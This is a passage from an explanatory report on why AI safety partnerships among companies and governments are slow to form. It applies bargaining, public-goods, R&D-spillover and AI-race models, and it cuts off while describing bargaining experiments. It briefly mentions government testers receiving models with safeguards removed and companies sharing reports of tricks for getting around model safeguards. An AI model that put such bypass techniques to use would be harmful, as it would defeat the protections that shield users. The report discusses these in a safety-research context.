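# Why AI safety partnerships among companies and governments take years to form

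## What these partnerships are and how to time their formation

In an AI safety partnership, AI companies share work, money or information, among themselves or with a government, to reduce the harm that AI systems may do. Several writers on AI policy hold that such partnerships take years to build. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that building four institutions "may take years or decades": national rules for the largest AI training runs, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty on the export of advanced chips, and a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together.

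*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a narrower goal would take: securing AI companies against attackers, measured on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. By its estimate, a company can reach level 3, which keeps out moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two to three years, both with private money. Level 5, a defence against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also thinks the United States is "years away" from that kind of protection. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), cooperation on AI safety needs sustained commitment "over years or decades".

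These claims concern different stretches of time. The five years in Gekker and colleagues' estimate would mostly go to secure buildings, new hardware and counterintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is about how long partners must stay committed, and its example is a 2023 US order that made companies share safety details with the government until a new administration dropped it. Only Belfield writes about founding institutions, and he relies on a comparison with nuclear energy. The IAEA was 67 years old when he wrote, but an agency's age is a poor guide to how long it took to found. President Eisenhower proposed the idea behind the IAEA only a few years before it opened in 1957, though the wider regime of treaties and inspections took decades.

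All of these are forecasts or analogies, and a long lead time is a convenient argument for people who want governments to start now. Three employees of Irregular, including Gekker, helped write *AI Security Priorities*. Irregular sells security testing to AI developers, and the three disclose that the partnerships they recommend could enlarge its market.

The delay matters more now than when Belfield wrote. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a loud argument in AI policy circles over whether it is already too late to avert disaster, because some people expect AI systems that can train their own successors as early as the summer of 2027. Hashim and colleagues think it is too early to give up on policy. Still, if a partnership takes three years to go from proposal to first result, one proposed at the end of 2026 will produce that result at the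 end of 2029.

### The main AI actors

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit on frontier AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, and whose members by late 2025 also included Amazon and Meta (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. A November 2026 Associated Press article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but CAISI remains the more familiar name. The UK AI Security Institute is its British counterpart and has about eight times its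 budget.

### Kinds of partnership, by what members give up

AI safety partnerships range from signed statements of intent to organizations that can punish their members. The most useful way to sort them is by what members must hand over, because that is what the parties negotiate.

| Kind of arrangement | What a member gives up | Familiar example | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Some freedom to act otherwise without embarrassment | The White House Accord of September 2026 | The text itself |
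| Information-sharing body | Secrecy about its own faults and incidents | FS-ISAC, where banks exchange warnings of cyberattacks | First report that members exchange |
| Research consortium | Money, staff and sole ownership of results | SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium | First shared result |
| Standards body | Engineers' time and the freedom to do things its own way | IEEE, home of the Wi-Fi standard | First published standard |
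| Self-regulatory organisation | The last word on its own conduct | The American nuclear operators' institute, INPO | First inspection or ruling |
| Testing agreement with a government | Control over who sees a product before release | CAISI's agreements with AI companies | First completed test |

*Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that under agreements made in May 2026, the three companies let CAISI examine their models before public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. It said that developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so its staff can see what the models would do without them. A company that does this gives a government the most dangerous form of its product at the time when a leak would do the company the most harm.

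Sharing information looks easier by comparison, but it can become harder. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, warned that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government already faces hurdles and will probably be insufficient as companies stand to lose more from transparency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a bipartisan group of senators had raised the idea of a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI, like those that banks and other industries already use.

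Real partnerships often combine more than one of these kinds. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, runs both an information-sharing arrangement and a fund for independent safety research. Some proposals go further than anything in the table. In the late stages of Belfield's plan, the joint project would get the best chips first, perhaps exclusively, so private companies would in effect give up training the largest models on their own.

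In AI safety, a public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which companies and a government body share work, money or information towards a stated goal. This is broader than the term's usual use for contracts to build things like toll roads and hospitals. Gekker and colleagues include secure data centres, government attacks that test a company's defences, joint research, common security rules and plain subsidies. An average formation time that combined signed statements with jointly built data centres would mean very little.

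### Free-riding, spillover and pre-competitive research

Free-riding means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. Suppose one company spends a year developing a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, then publishes it. Its rivals can use the test immediately. Every company wants the test to exist but would prefer that another company develop it, so there is a real chance that nobody will. OpenAI described a similar problem in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), warning that competitive pressure could lead companies to under-invest in safety even though cooperation would benefit them all.

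Spillover is the share of one company's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. It is high for a published test and close to zero for a training method kept secret. When spillover is high, companies have less reason to do research alone and more reason to fund it jointly. Security has a related problem, except that the benefit goes mostly to the public. Gekker and colleagues point out that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while the gain in national security spreads across society.

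Pre-competitive research is research that rivals can share because it comes before the stage at which their products compete. Two chip makers may both need better ways to measure defects on a silicon wafer while competing over whose chips are faster. SEMATECH is the standard example and the subject of the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. An opinion article in The Fulcrum proposes a narrow, temporary AI version that would fund research "that the market undersupplies".

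How much of AI safety is pre-competitive in this sense is debatable. Tests for dangerous abilities fit the description well, but methods for making a model follow instructions reliably fit it badly, because customers also pay for reliability, and a company that shares such a method may be giving away part of its product. Felstead expects companies that cooperate on safety to keep competing on everything else, which is plausible only to the extent that safety can be separated from the rest.

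### The steps of formation

A partnership usually passes through seven steps and can stall at any of them. Someone proposes it, someone convenes the parties, and the parties then agree on scope and members, choose a legal form, find money, hire staff, and produce a first joint output.

Many proposed partnerships never get past the idea stage. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage discusses one of the best known, a "CERN for AI", which would pool AI development across countries as the CERN laboratory near Geneva does for particle physics. He thinks the biggest obstacle to real support is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and nations. He says he was wrong to blame opposing interests at first, and he now ranks them second.

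A convener needs the trust of every party, which tends to rule out the parties themselves. Gekker and colleagues suggest neutral third parties, and cite RAND's own task force, in which AI companies, government security experts and academics are working out what level 5 security should require. (Several of the authors work at RAND.)

Conflicts emerge when prospective partners try to agree on scope and members. Companies have to decide what they will share and with whom, and antitrust law (US competition law) forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even where their fears have little basis in law. This may have happened in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested models together but used only models already on the market. An article in Lawfare suggests that they may have feared scrutiny if they had gone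 further, but this is a guess, and ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain the choice. Governments have trouble agreeing on scope too. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists differing national priorities, unequal resources and sensitive data among the obstacles to joint work by national AI safety institutes.

A partnership's legal form can be a contract, a new non-profit or an act of a legislature. Legislation is slow, but a body can start work without it, so the steps need not come in strict order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. A committee of the House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2026, more than two years after CAISI's predecessor began.

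The free-rider problem is clearest in funding. One solution is for a few large companies to pay at the start. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that companies, civil society groups and universities founded ten years ago, began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft. CAISI instead relies on government funding of $10 million a year.

Staff can be harder to secure than money. CAISI's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of its parent institute was filling in. Partnerships that handle secrets may also have to impose strict security on their staff. Belfield says that at the highest security levels, researchers used to working in a technology company would face intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, a ban on personal phones, and small windowless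 rooms. He expects this to hurt recruitment badly and slow the research.

A partnership's first output can also take a long time, even when everyone is willing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns that highly secure computing has long lead times. Belfield's project would face the same problem in its first phase, because other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, and the partners would have to commit to the next one and wait for it.

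### Formation time

Formation time is the time from the first public proposal of a partnership to its first joint output. It has two parts, divided by the signing of the agreement, and delays in each part have different causes. The parties mostly bargain until they sign, then mostly hire, buy and build.

How long a partnership took to form depends on which dates are chosen, as an invented example shows. In March 2021 a researcher publishes a plan for AI companies to keep a common register of dangerous model failures. Nothing happens until July 2023, when an industry association calls a first formal meeting. Four companies sign an agreement in November 2023, and the register's first joint report appears in March 2024. A spokesman for one of the companies counts from the signature to the report and says the partnership took four months. He would get the same figure by counting from the first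 meeting to the signature. A critic counts from the researcher's plan to the report and says it took three years. Both are correct, but a full account would give 32 months from the plan to the agreement and four more to the report. This breakdown shows that faster hiring could have saved at most four months.

The start date is often the hardest part of timing a real partnership's formation. It makes more sense to count from the first public document that describes roughly who should join and what they should do together than from a general appeal. In July 2019, for example, OpenAI published a paper urging companies to cooperate on safety, but it recommended general strategies, such as more transparency and technical collaboration. In September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's engagement with Anthropic and Google on safety had been under way for several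 weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Counted from the 2019 paper, those talks took seven years to begin. Private talks that precede the first specific public proposal will usually go uncounted, so the measured time is if anything too short.

End dates are also hard to set. A statement of principles is complete on the day it is signed, so the second part of its formation time is zero and it looks quick to form compared with a body that has to carry out work. Some outputs are never made public. The Associated Press reports that CAISI stopped publishing its findings on AI models in 2026, and outsiders cannot date a test that nobody announces. A proposal that has not produced a partnership, such as the "CERN for AI" so far, has a start date but no end date. An average over the partnerships that did form leaves out such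 proposals, so it makes formation look faster than it is.

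## Theory of why rivals who would gain from cooperating still wait

Economists have several explanations for why companies fail to set up joint bodies that would benefit all of them, or take years to do so. Companies may wait for others to pay, hold out for better terms, worry about helping a rival, or race so hard that they neglect safety. Each explanation has its own model in which every company does what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do, so a partnership can fail without anyone being foolish or malicious.

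### Voluntary participation

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, unless their group is small or something compels them to contribute or rewards them for it. One reply is that they could sign a contract, because if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost leaves everyone better off, and the parties only have to find it. The Coase theorem follows this reasoning and holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient result.

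Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that nobody has to take part in the bargaining. In their two-stage model, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and those who join then bargain with each other without friction.

Suppose five AI companies are considering a joint testing body that would cost $100 million and be worth $30 million to each of them, whether or not they pay. Three companies would not build it on their own, because their combined benefit would be only $90 million. Four would, because each would pay $25 million and come out $5 million ahead. The fifth would then gain the full $30 million without paying. If it joined instead, each of the five would pay $20 million and come out $10 million ahead.

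Each company therefore wants to be the one that stays out. A partnership of all five is unstable, because any member can leave, expect the other four to carry on, and triple its gain. A partnership of four is stable, because if any member left, the project would fail and that member would lose its $5 million. But the model doesn't determine which company gets to stay out.

If the five companies decide at the same moment and have no way to settle who joins, each might as well toss a coin. Compared with staying out, joining earns a company $5 million more if exactly three others join and $20 million less if all four others do. If every company joins with probability one half, the first case comes up four times in 16 and the second once in 16, so the two effects cancel and no company has a reason to change its odds. At least four of the five then join with a probability of 6 in 32, so a body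 that would create $50 million of net value has less than a one in five chance of forming.

Dixit and Olson found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs ruled out the efficient one. Suppose taking part in the talks costs each of the five companies $300,000 in staff and legal time, 1% of what the body is worth to it. If all five are equally likely to join, no probability of joining makes it worthwhile, so they all stay away. An arrangement with four named payers and one named outsider would still work at the same cost, so the outcome depends largely on whether the companies can agree on their roles beforehand.

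If every company promised to pay only if all five do, the promise would be hard to believe. If it were believed, each company would pay, because refusing would leave it with nothing instead of a gain of $10 million. But once four companies have joined, they would each gain $5 million by going ahead without the fifth, and the fifth knows it. A law that made all five pay would leave each with $10 million, twice what a voluntary payer gets, so companies that expect to end up paying have a reason to ask for one.

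Rivals may still wait even when members can shut out non-members. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) studied goods that members can deny to outsiders and found cases in which too little gets built because some parties do better by staying out at first and negotiating access later. For example, a testing body that has already paid for its laboratory would find it hard to refuse a latecomer's money. *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen) found that voluntary bargaining is efficient with two players but can fail with more. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran together in 2025 are consistent with this, since they involved only two companies, but they are a single case.

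The one-round participation game leads to no partnership or to one with a member missing. To add delay, suppose the five companies can try again after each failure, and each round of delay reduces the value of eventual success by a tenth. Failure now does less harm, so each company is less eager to join. In the symmetric equilibrium, each joins with a probability of about 32%, and the chance that four or more join falls to about 4% a round. Success then takes 25 rounds on average, which is over six years if the companies meet every quarter. Real people may do better, as Hong and Lim (2016) found when they tested the original one-round game in a laboratory.

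### War of attrition over terms

Companies that have all decided to join can still disagree about the terms. If each side would rather have an agreement than none, but wants it on its own terms, they may end up in a war of attrition, where each puts up with delay in the hope that the other gives way first. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared negotiation in a standards committee with a market in which one company goes ahead and hopes that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to end in agreement, and it performed better than the market even after they took the value of speed into account.

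The expected delay for two equal sides can be derived in a few lines. Suppose two groups of AI companies want a common safety test, and each has already built its own. Having its own test chosen is worth $60 million more to a group than adopting the other's. This difference is the prize, D. Until they agree, each group loses $2 million a month on duplicated work, which is the monthly cost, c. The derivation leaves out discounting, so a dollar next year counts as much as a dollar today.

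Each group has some chance h of giving way in any given month. Holding out for one more month costs the other group c and brings it an expected gain of h × D. If the gain were larger than the cost, that group would never give way, and if it were smaller, it would give way immediately. Both groups are willing to keep waiting, and also willing to stop, only when the two are equal:

h = c ÷ D = 2 ÷ 60 = 1/30 per month

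Either group can end the dispute, so agreement arrives at twice that rate, 1/15 per month. The average wait is the inverse:

Expected delay = D ÷ 2c = 60 ÷ 4 = 15 months

If a crisis raises the cost of having no common test to $10 million a month, the expected delay falls to three months (60 ÷ 20).

Such disputes would last 15 months on average, but half would end within about ten months and roughly one in seven would last longer than 30. Talks that drag on for three years therefore don't prove that the stakes are unusually high or that someone is negotiating in bad faith.

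Each group expects to lose $30 million while it waits (15 months at $2 million a month), and an even chance at the $60 million prize is also worth $30 million. On average, waiting therefore uses up everything the groups stand to gain. The crisis brings agreement sooner but doesn't reduce the expected loss, because three months at $10 million a month also comes to $30 million. If the groups tossed a coin on the first day instead, each would be $30 million better off on average.

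The winner could also pay the loser $30 million. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, give two reasons why standards bodies discourage such payments. Payments between rivals can raise antitrust problems because consumers rarely take part in the negotiations, and companies might put forward weak proposals in order to be paid to drop them. A company could instead offer a favour in a later negotiation, but it may not keep its word.

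Farrell and Simcoe also found a benefit to waiting. In their model, each side privately knows how good its own proposal is. The side with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and wins, whereas a coin toss would often pick the worse proposal. But the delay grows in proportion to what they call vested interest, which is the winner's share of the benefits minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. If the winner gets 60% and the loser 40%, vested interest is 0.5. If the split is 80 to 20, it is 3, and the delay is six times as long. Waiting is least worthwhile when both proposals are good, because the sides wait a long time to find out which is slightly better.

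They therefore suggest patent licensing rules, which can shrink the gap between winning and losing, and a neutral party that lets the sides argue for a while and then breaks the tie, even if it knows nothing about the proposals. A government could do the same by setting a date on which it will choose for itself and promising to accept any agreement reached before then. A later survey, *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), adds two more ways to limit deadlock: starting before companies have committed to their own designs, and agreeing on a framework that leaves out the disputed parts. Such a framework can be agreed quickly, but the partnership it produces is weak.

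Of the four models, the war of attrition most directly predicts delay, and Simcoe's work on internet standards supports it by linking signs of vested interest to slower decisions. But the formula assumes that the sides are equal. If everyone expects one company to get its way, the others may concede at once; Farrell and Simcoe think that IBM may once have had this position in computing. The effect of a crisis is also less certain than the example suggests, because an accident that discredited one of the two tests could raise the prize as well as the losses from delay. If both rose fivefold, the wait would still be 15 months. The formula also covers only the time to reach agreement, so hiring staff and doing the work would take additional time.

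### Research with spillovers

A company may also hold back because joint research would help its competitors. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) is the standard treatment of this problem. In its model, two companies sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do to lower its production costs, and then both choose how much to sell. Research that cuts one company's unit cost by x also cuts its rival's by βx for free, where the fraction β is called the spillover.

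The companies can choose their research levels together, to maximise their combined profit, while still competing for customers. Whether they do more research this way depends on how costs affect sales. When the demand curve is a straight line, a one-dollar cut in a company's own cost raises its sales by twice as much as a one-dollar cut in its rival's cost lowers them.

When company 1 cuts its cost by a dollar, company 2's cost also falls by β. Company 1's sales rise by 2 − β. Company 2's sales change by 2β − 1, because it gains 2β from its own lower cost and loses 1 from its rival's. A company that plans alone counts only the change in its own sales, 2 − β. Two companies that plan together count both changes, which add up to 1 + β. Joint planning leads to more research only when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means β must be above one half. When β is one half, a company's research doesn't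 change its rival's sales.

For example, suppose the market price is 200 minus total sales, both companies start with a unit cost of 100, and lowering that cost by x requires x² in research spending.

| Spillover (β) | Cost saving from each company's research, planned separately | Cost saving from each company's research, planned together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
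| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |

In a later erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin explained that a reversed inequality and some misprints had obscured their result for small spillovers, which is the more worrying one. With a spillover of 0.2, joint planning raises each company's profit by about 7% but reduces research by 40%. Both companies would gladly form this partnership even though it reduces their research, so an agreement between rivals to work together on safety is not in itself good news.

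A partnership can also share its results, which raises the spillover to 1. If the two companies in the example planned together and shared everything, each would choose a saving of 40, more than in any row of the table. In the model, however, the companies are equals. A company with a lead would lose it by sharing everything with its rival, so it has the least reason to join the kind of partnership that does the most research.

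Most AI safety work doesn't lower production costs, so applying the model to it takes some judgement about how much of the benefit reaches rivals and how many customers the work wins from them. Tests for dangerous abilities, which section 1 gave as an example of pre-competitive research, should be well above one half once published. Reports of tricks for getting around a model's safeguards should be too, if the tricks also work on other companies' models. Work that prevents a serious accident may be above one half even if the method stays secret, because an accident at one company could bring public anger and new rules on all of them. Guarding one company's buildings does little for other companies, so it is probably below one half. Secret methods for making a model more reliable probably are too.

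In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, suggested several subjects for joint work, including shared benchmarks, datasets for safety research, ways to formally verify what a system can do, and defences against the misuse of synthetic media. Most of these look like high-spillover work. They also warned that research ideas, data and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans. If so, even high-spillover work may be difficult to share.

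The exact threshold of one half depends on assuming two companies and linear demand, and it would change under other assumptions. The model predicts that a partnership will be useful where spillovers are high and weak or not worth having where they are low, but it doesn't predict when one will form.

### The AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with no partnership between them. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

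Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But among n equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). That safety level, or complete safety if the figure is above 1, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the figure is at most 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

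Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so the largest possible capability gap is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
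| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A partnership could lower the 60% in the first row to 50% by merging two of the five teams, or to 20% by halving the enmity among all five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects, shared technology and agreement on common aims.

Sharing information is riskier. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, so a body whose members exchange test results could make the race more dangerous. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote. Rivals could perhaps avoid both problems by sharing faults and methods but keeping capability results private. That is hard for the most important tests, those for dangerous abilities, because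 they measure capability.

The model assumes that the teams cannot sign agreements, so it does not show that they would fail to form a partnership. It gives a rough idea of how much is lost without one. Its percentages are not forecasts, and they assume a race with a single finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be an endless race in which companies compete to stay ahead, and that being first may matter less than people assume.

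Askell and colleagues look at when a company in a race would cooperate, by which they mean keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let a be its payoff if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d if neither cooperates. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

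From this inequality they derive five conditions that favour cooperation:

- high trust (a high p)
- shared upside (a high a)
- low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates alone (b is not too bad)
- low advantage, meaning that it gains little by exploiting the other (a low c)
- shared downside (a low d)

With a = 10, b = −8, c = 6 and d = 0, a company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If outside inspectors detected cheating early, so that a company cooperating alone lost only 2 (b = −2), it would need to be only a little more than one-third sure. But if the race were so close that a company gained 12 by exploiting the other (c = 12), it should not cooperate however much it trusted the other, because cheating would bring a higher payoff whatever the other did. Askell and colleagues also expect close competition among the leading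 companies to make cooperation harder.

Their advice also suggests why a partnership may form late. They recommend that companies open up to each other gradually, so that each step risks little. Each step takes time because a company has to see how its partner behaved before it risks more, and a single bad experience can reduce trust.

### The cost of bringing everyone together

Negotiation takes more work as the number of parties grows. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two companies form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. If each pair needed its own confidentiality agreement and each agreement took lawyers three weeks, five companies would need 30 weeks of legal work. Adding two government bodies would raise the total to 21 pairs and 63 weeks.

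This is close to a worst case, because lawyers can work on several agreements at once, and a central body with a standard contract needs only one agreement per member, which means seven instead of 21. The arithmetic mainly supports having a convener and starting small. But starting small has a drawback in the participation game, where fewer than four members cannot pay for the body.

*Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2001) shows that costs paid before negotiations start can stop a deal that would benefit everyone. Say two companies must each spend $1 million on legal and security reviews before they can negotiate over a joint project worth $3 million. The project is worth more than the $2 million total cost, but if the weaker company expects to get only a quarter of the $3 million, it would spend $1 million to receive $750,000, so it stays away.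 The companies could first negotiate over who pays for the reviews, but that negotiation would have its own upfront costs and therefore the same problem.

Bargaining can also fail because a company knows more than its rivals about how far ahead it is. Suppose company B would gain $100 million if company A joined a body that shares safety research. Joining would cost A $90 million if its lead is large and $20 million if it is small. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two are equally likely. B can offer A concessions, such as extra votes or control over what gets published. Concessions worth $90 million would always be enough, but B would keep only $10 million. Concessions worth $20 million would be enough only if A's lead is small, so B would have an even chance of keeping $80 million, or $40 million on average. B therefore makes the lower offer. If A's lead is large, A refuses, even though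 both would have gained from a deal at $95 million.

A cannot solve this by telling B that its lead is large, because a company with a small lead would make the same claim. A could prove its lead by showing B its research, but that would give the lead away. If B can make a better offer later, the two may still reach a deal after a delay. But then a company with a small lead also has a reason to hold out, so B learns less from a refusal.

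### Repeated dealings, reputation and staff

These models mostly treat a partnership as a single decision, but real AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. For example, two companies might each earn 10 a year while both keep an agreement and nothing after it breaks down, with a cheater earning 15 a year until the other company notices. If that takes one year, keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as each company values next year's earnings at least a third as much as this year's. If it takes three years, that threshold rises to about 69%. An agreement is therefore much easier to sustain when members can check that the others are keeping it.

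Companies also have more reason to cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very fast, development becomes more like a one-off contest, which weakens that reason. A company that expects to have a decisive lead in two years has little reason to worry about a rival retaliating the year after.

Repeated dealings can also delay agreement. If the first agreement between companies becomes the template for later ones, its terms matter more. If that doubled the prize in the war-of-attrition example from $60 million to $120 million, the expected delay would also double, to 30 months. Reputation can help or hinder agreement too. A company known for keeping its word is easier to trust, but one known for giving way will face tougher demands next time, so it has a reason to hold out now.

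None of the four models includes staff who move between companies. Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, which raises the spillover even for methods their old employer tried to keep secret. They also know people on both sides, which probably makes it easier to arrange a first meeting. They have some idea of how far ahead their former employer is, which would ease the bargaining problem between companies A and B but could also make the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies worried about losing secrets this way may tell fewer staff about their most important work, which leaves fewer people able to take part in a joint project.

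## Laboratory experiments on forming groups and reaching agreement

The models in the last section predict what perfectly calculating players would do. To find out what people actually do, economists have volunteers, usually students, play simple games for money. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what each player stands to gain, which researchers would have to guess for real companies.

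### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had students in Amsterdam play a version of the participation game in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common fund. Each point in the fund gave each player 0.4 points in a low-return version of the game and 0.65 points in a high-return version. In both versions, contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off than keeping the points.

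Before contributing, each player said whether they would join a body whose members had to put in all 20 points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on whether to set the body up, and a single vote against was enough to stop it. The body cost 2 points, which its members shared. Outsiders could contribute or not as they liked. If they contributed nothing, the payoffs per round were as follows:

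| Members | Each member, low return | Each outsider, low return | Each member, high return | Each outsider, high return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| Four | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

In both versions, a body of three leaves its members better off, but the outsider gains much more. Players who cared only about their own points would accept this, but the eleven groups that played each version usually refused. When exactly three players volunteered, the low-return groups refused to go ahead in 77% of 65 cases, and the high-return groups in 63% of 59. When all four volunteered, the low-return groups refused in only 31% of cases and the high-return groups in 9%.

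The vote had to be unanimous, so one volunteer could block the body, and these figures overstate how many individuals objected. If the three volunteers voted independently, a 77% refusal rate would result if only about 40% of volunteers voted no.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unfair outcomes, and they point out that players refused less often in the high-return version, where refusing meant giving up more points. But the players may also have been bargaining. Low-return groups without a body still contributed an average of 4.2 points each, which gave each player about 22.5 points a round. By that measure, a member who turned down a body of three gave up less than one point, while bringing in the fourth player would add more than eight points in every later round. Since the groups stayed together, it is hard to tell whether players refused out of a sense of fairness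 or to make the outsider join.

If it was an attempt, it often worked. The number of bodies rose over the 20 rounds, and the whole increase came from bodies with all four players. In the last five rounds of the low-return version, groups with four volunteers set up a body 94% of the time. Players who could set up a body contributed an average of 10.6 points in that version, compared with 5.0 for players who could not. In the high-return version the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, the low-return groups had a body in place in only 43% of rounds.

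In the five-company example in section 2, a promise to pay only if everyone paid was hard to believe, because four companies would still gain $5 million each by going ahead without the fifth. The Amsterdam results make that promise more believable. They also suggest that the partnership would be larger than the theory predicts but would form later. Each refusal delayed the students by a few minutes, but it would delay companies that met quarterly by three months. If the fifth company never joined, they might never build the body.

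### Large groups and pairs

Some joint projects are only as good as their weakest member. If five AI companies each hold a copy of a file describing how to get dangerous help from a model, the file is only as safe as the copy at the company with the worst security. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game with this structure in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*.

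Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

Nobody can gain by free-riding here. If everyone else chooses 7, the best choice is also 7, so the only reason to choose less is doubt about the others. If players consider only 1 and 7, choosing 1 always pays 70 cents, while choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 10 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore better only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others to reach that chance. With one partner, just over 50% is enough,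 but with 14 others who choose independently, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each. For a company that depends on four others, the figure is about 84%.

In Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's experiment, seven large groups of 14 to 16 players played for ten rounds. The lowest choice in every group fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what the others will do even when they all know which outcome is best.

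Pairs also have the advantage that the player with the lower number can raise the result alone, and the partner will notice. In a group of 15, if two people choose 1, neither can raise the result without the other. This supports starting a partnership with two companies and adding others once the first two have a track record. But companies can talk, sign contracts and inspect each other, which the players could not do, so the collapse of the large groups is a poor guide to how a partnership with good inspections would fare. It may be a better guide to one that relies on public promises, because the other members can't tell from a promise how much effort a company is making.

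### The deadline effect

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, studied when people settle, using data from several experiments. Two players bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a chance of winning a cash prize, and the prize could be different for each player. If the players did not agree before time ran out, neither got any tickets.

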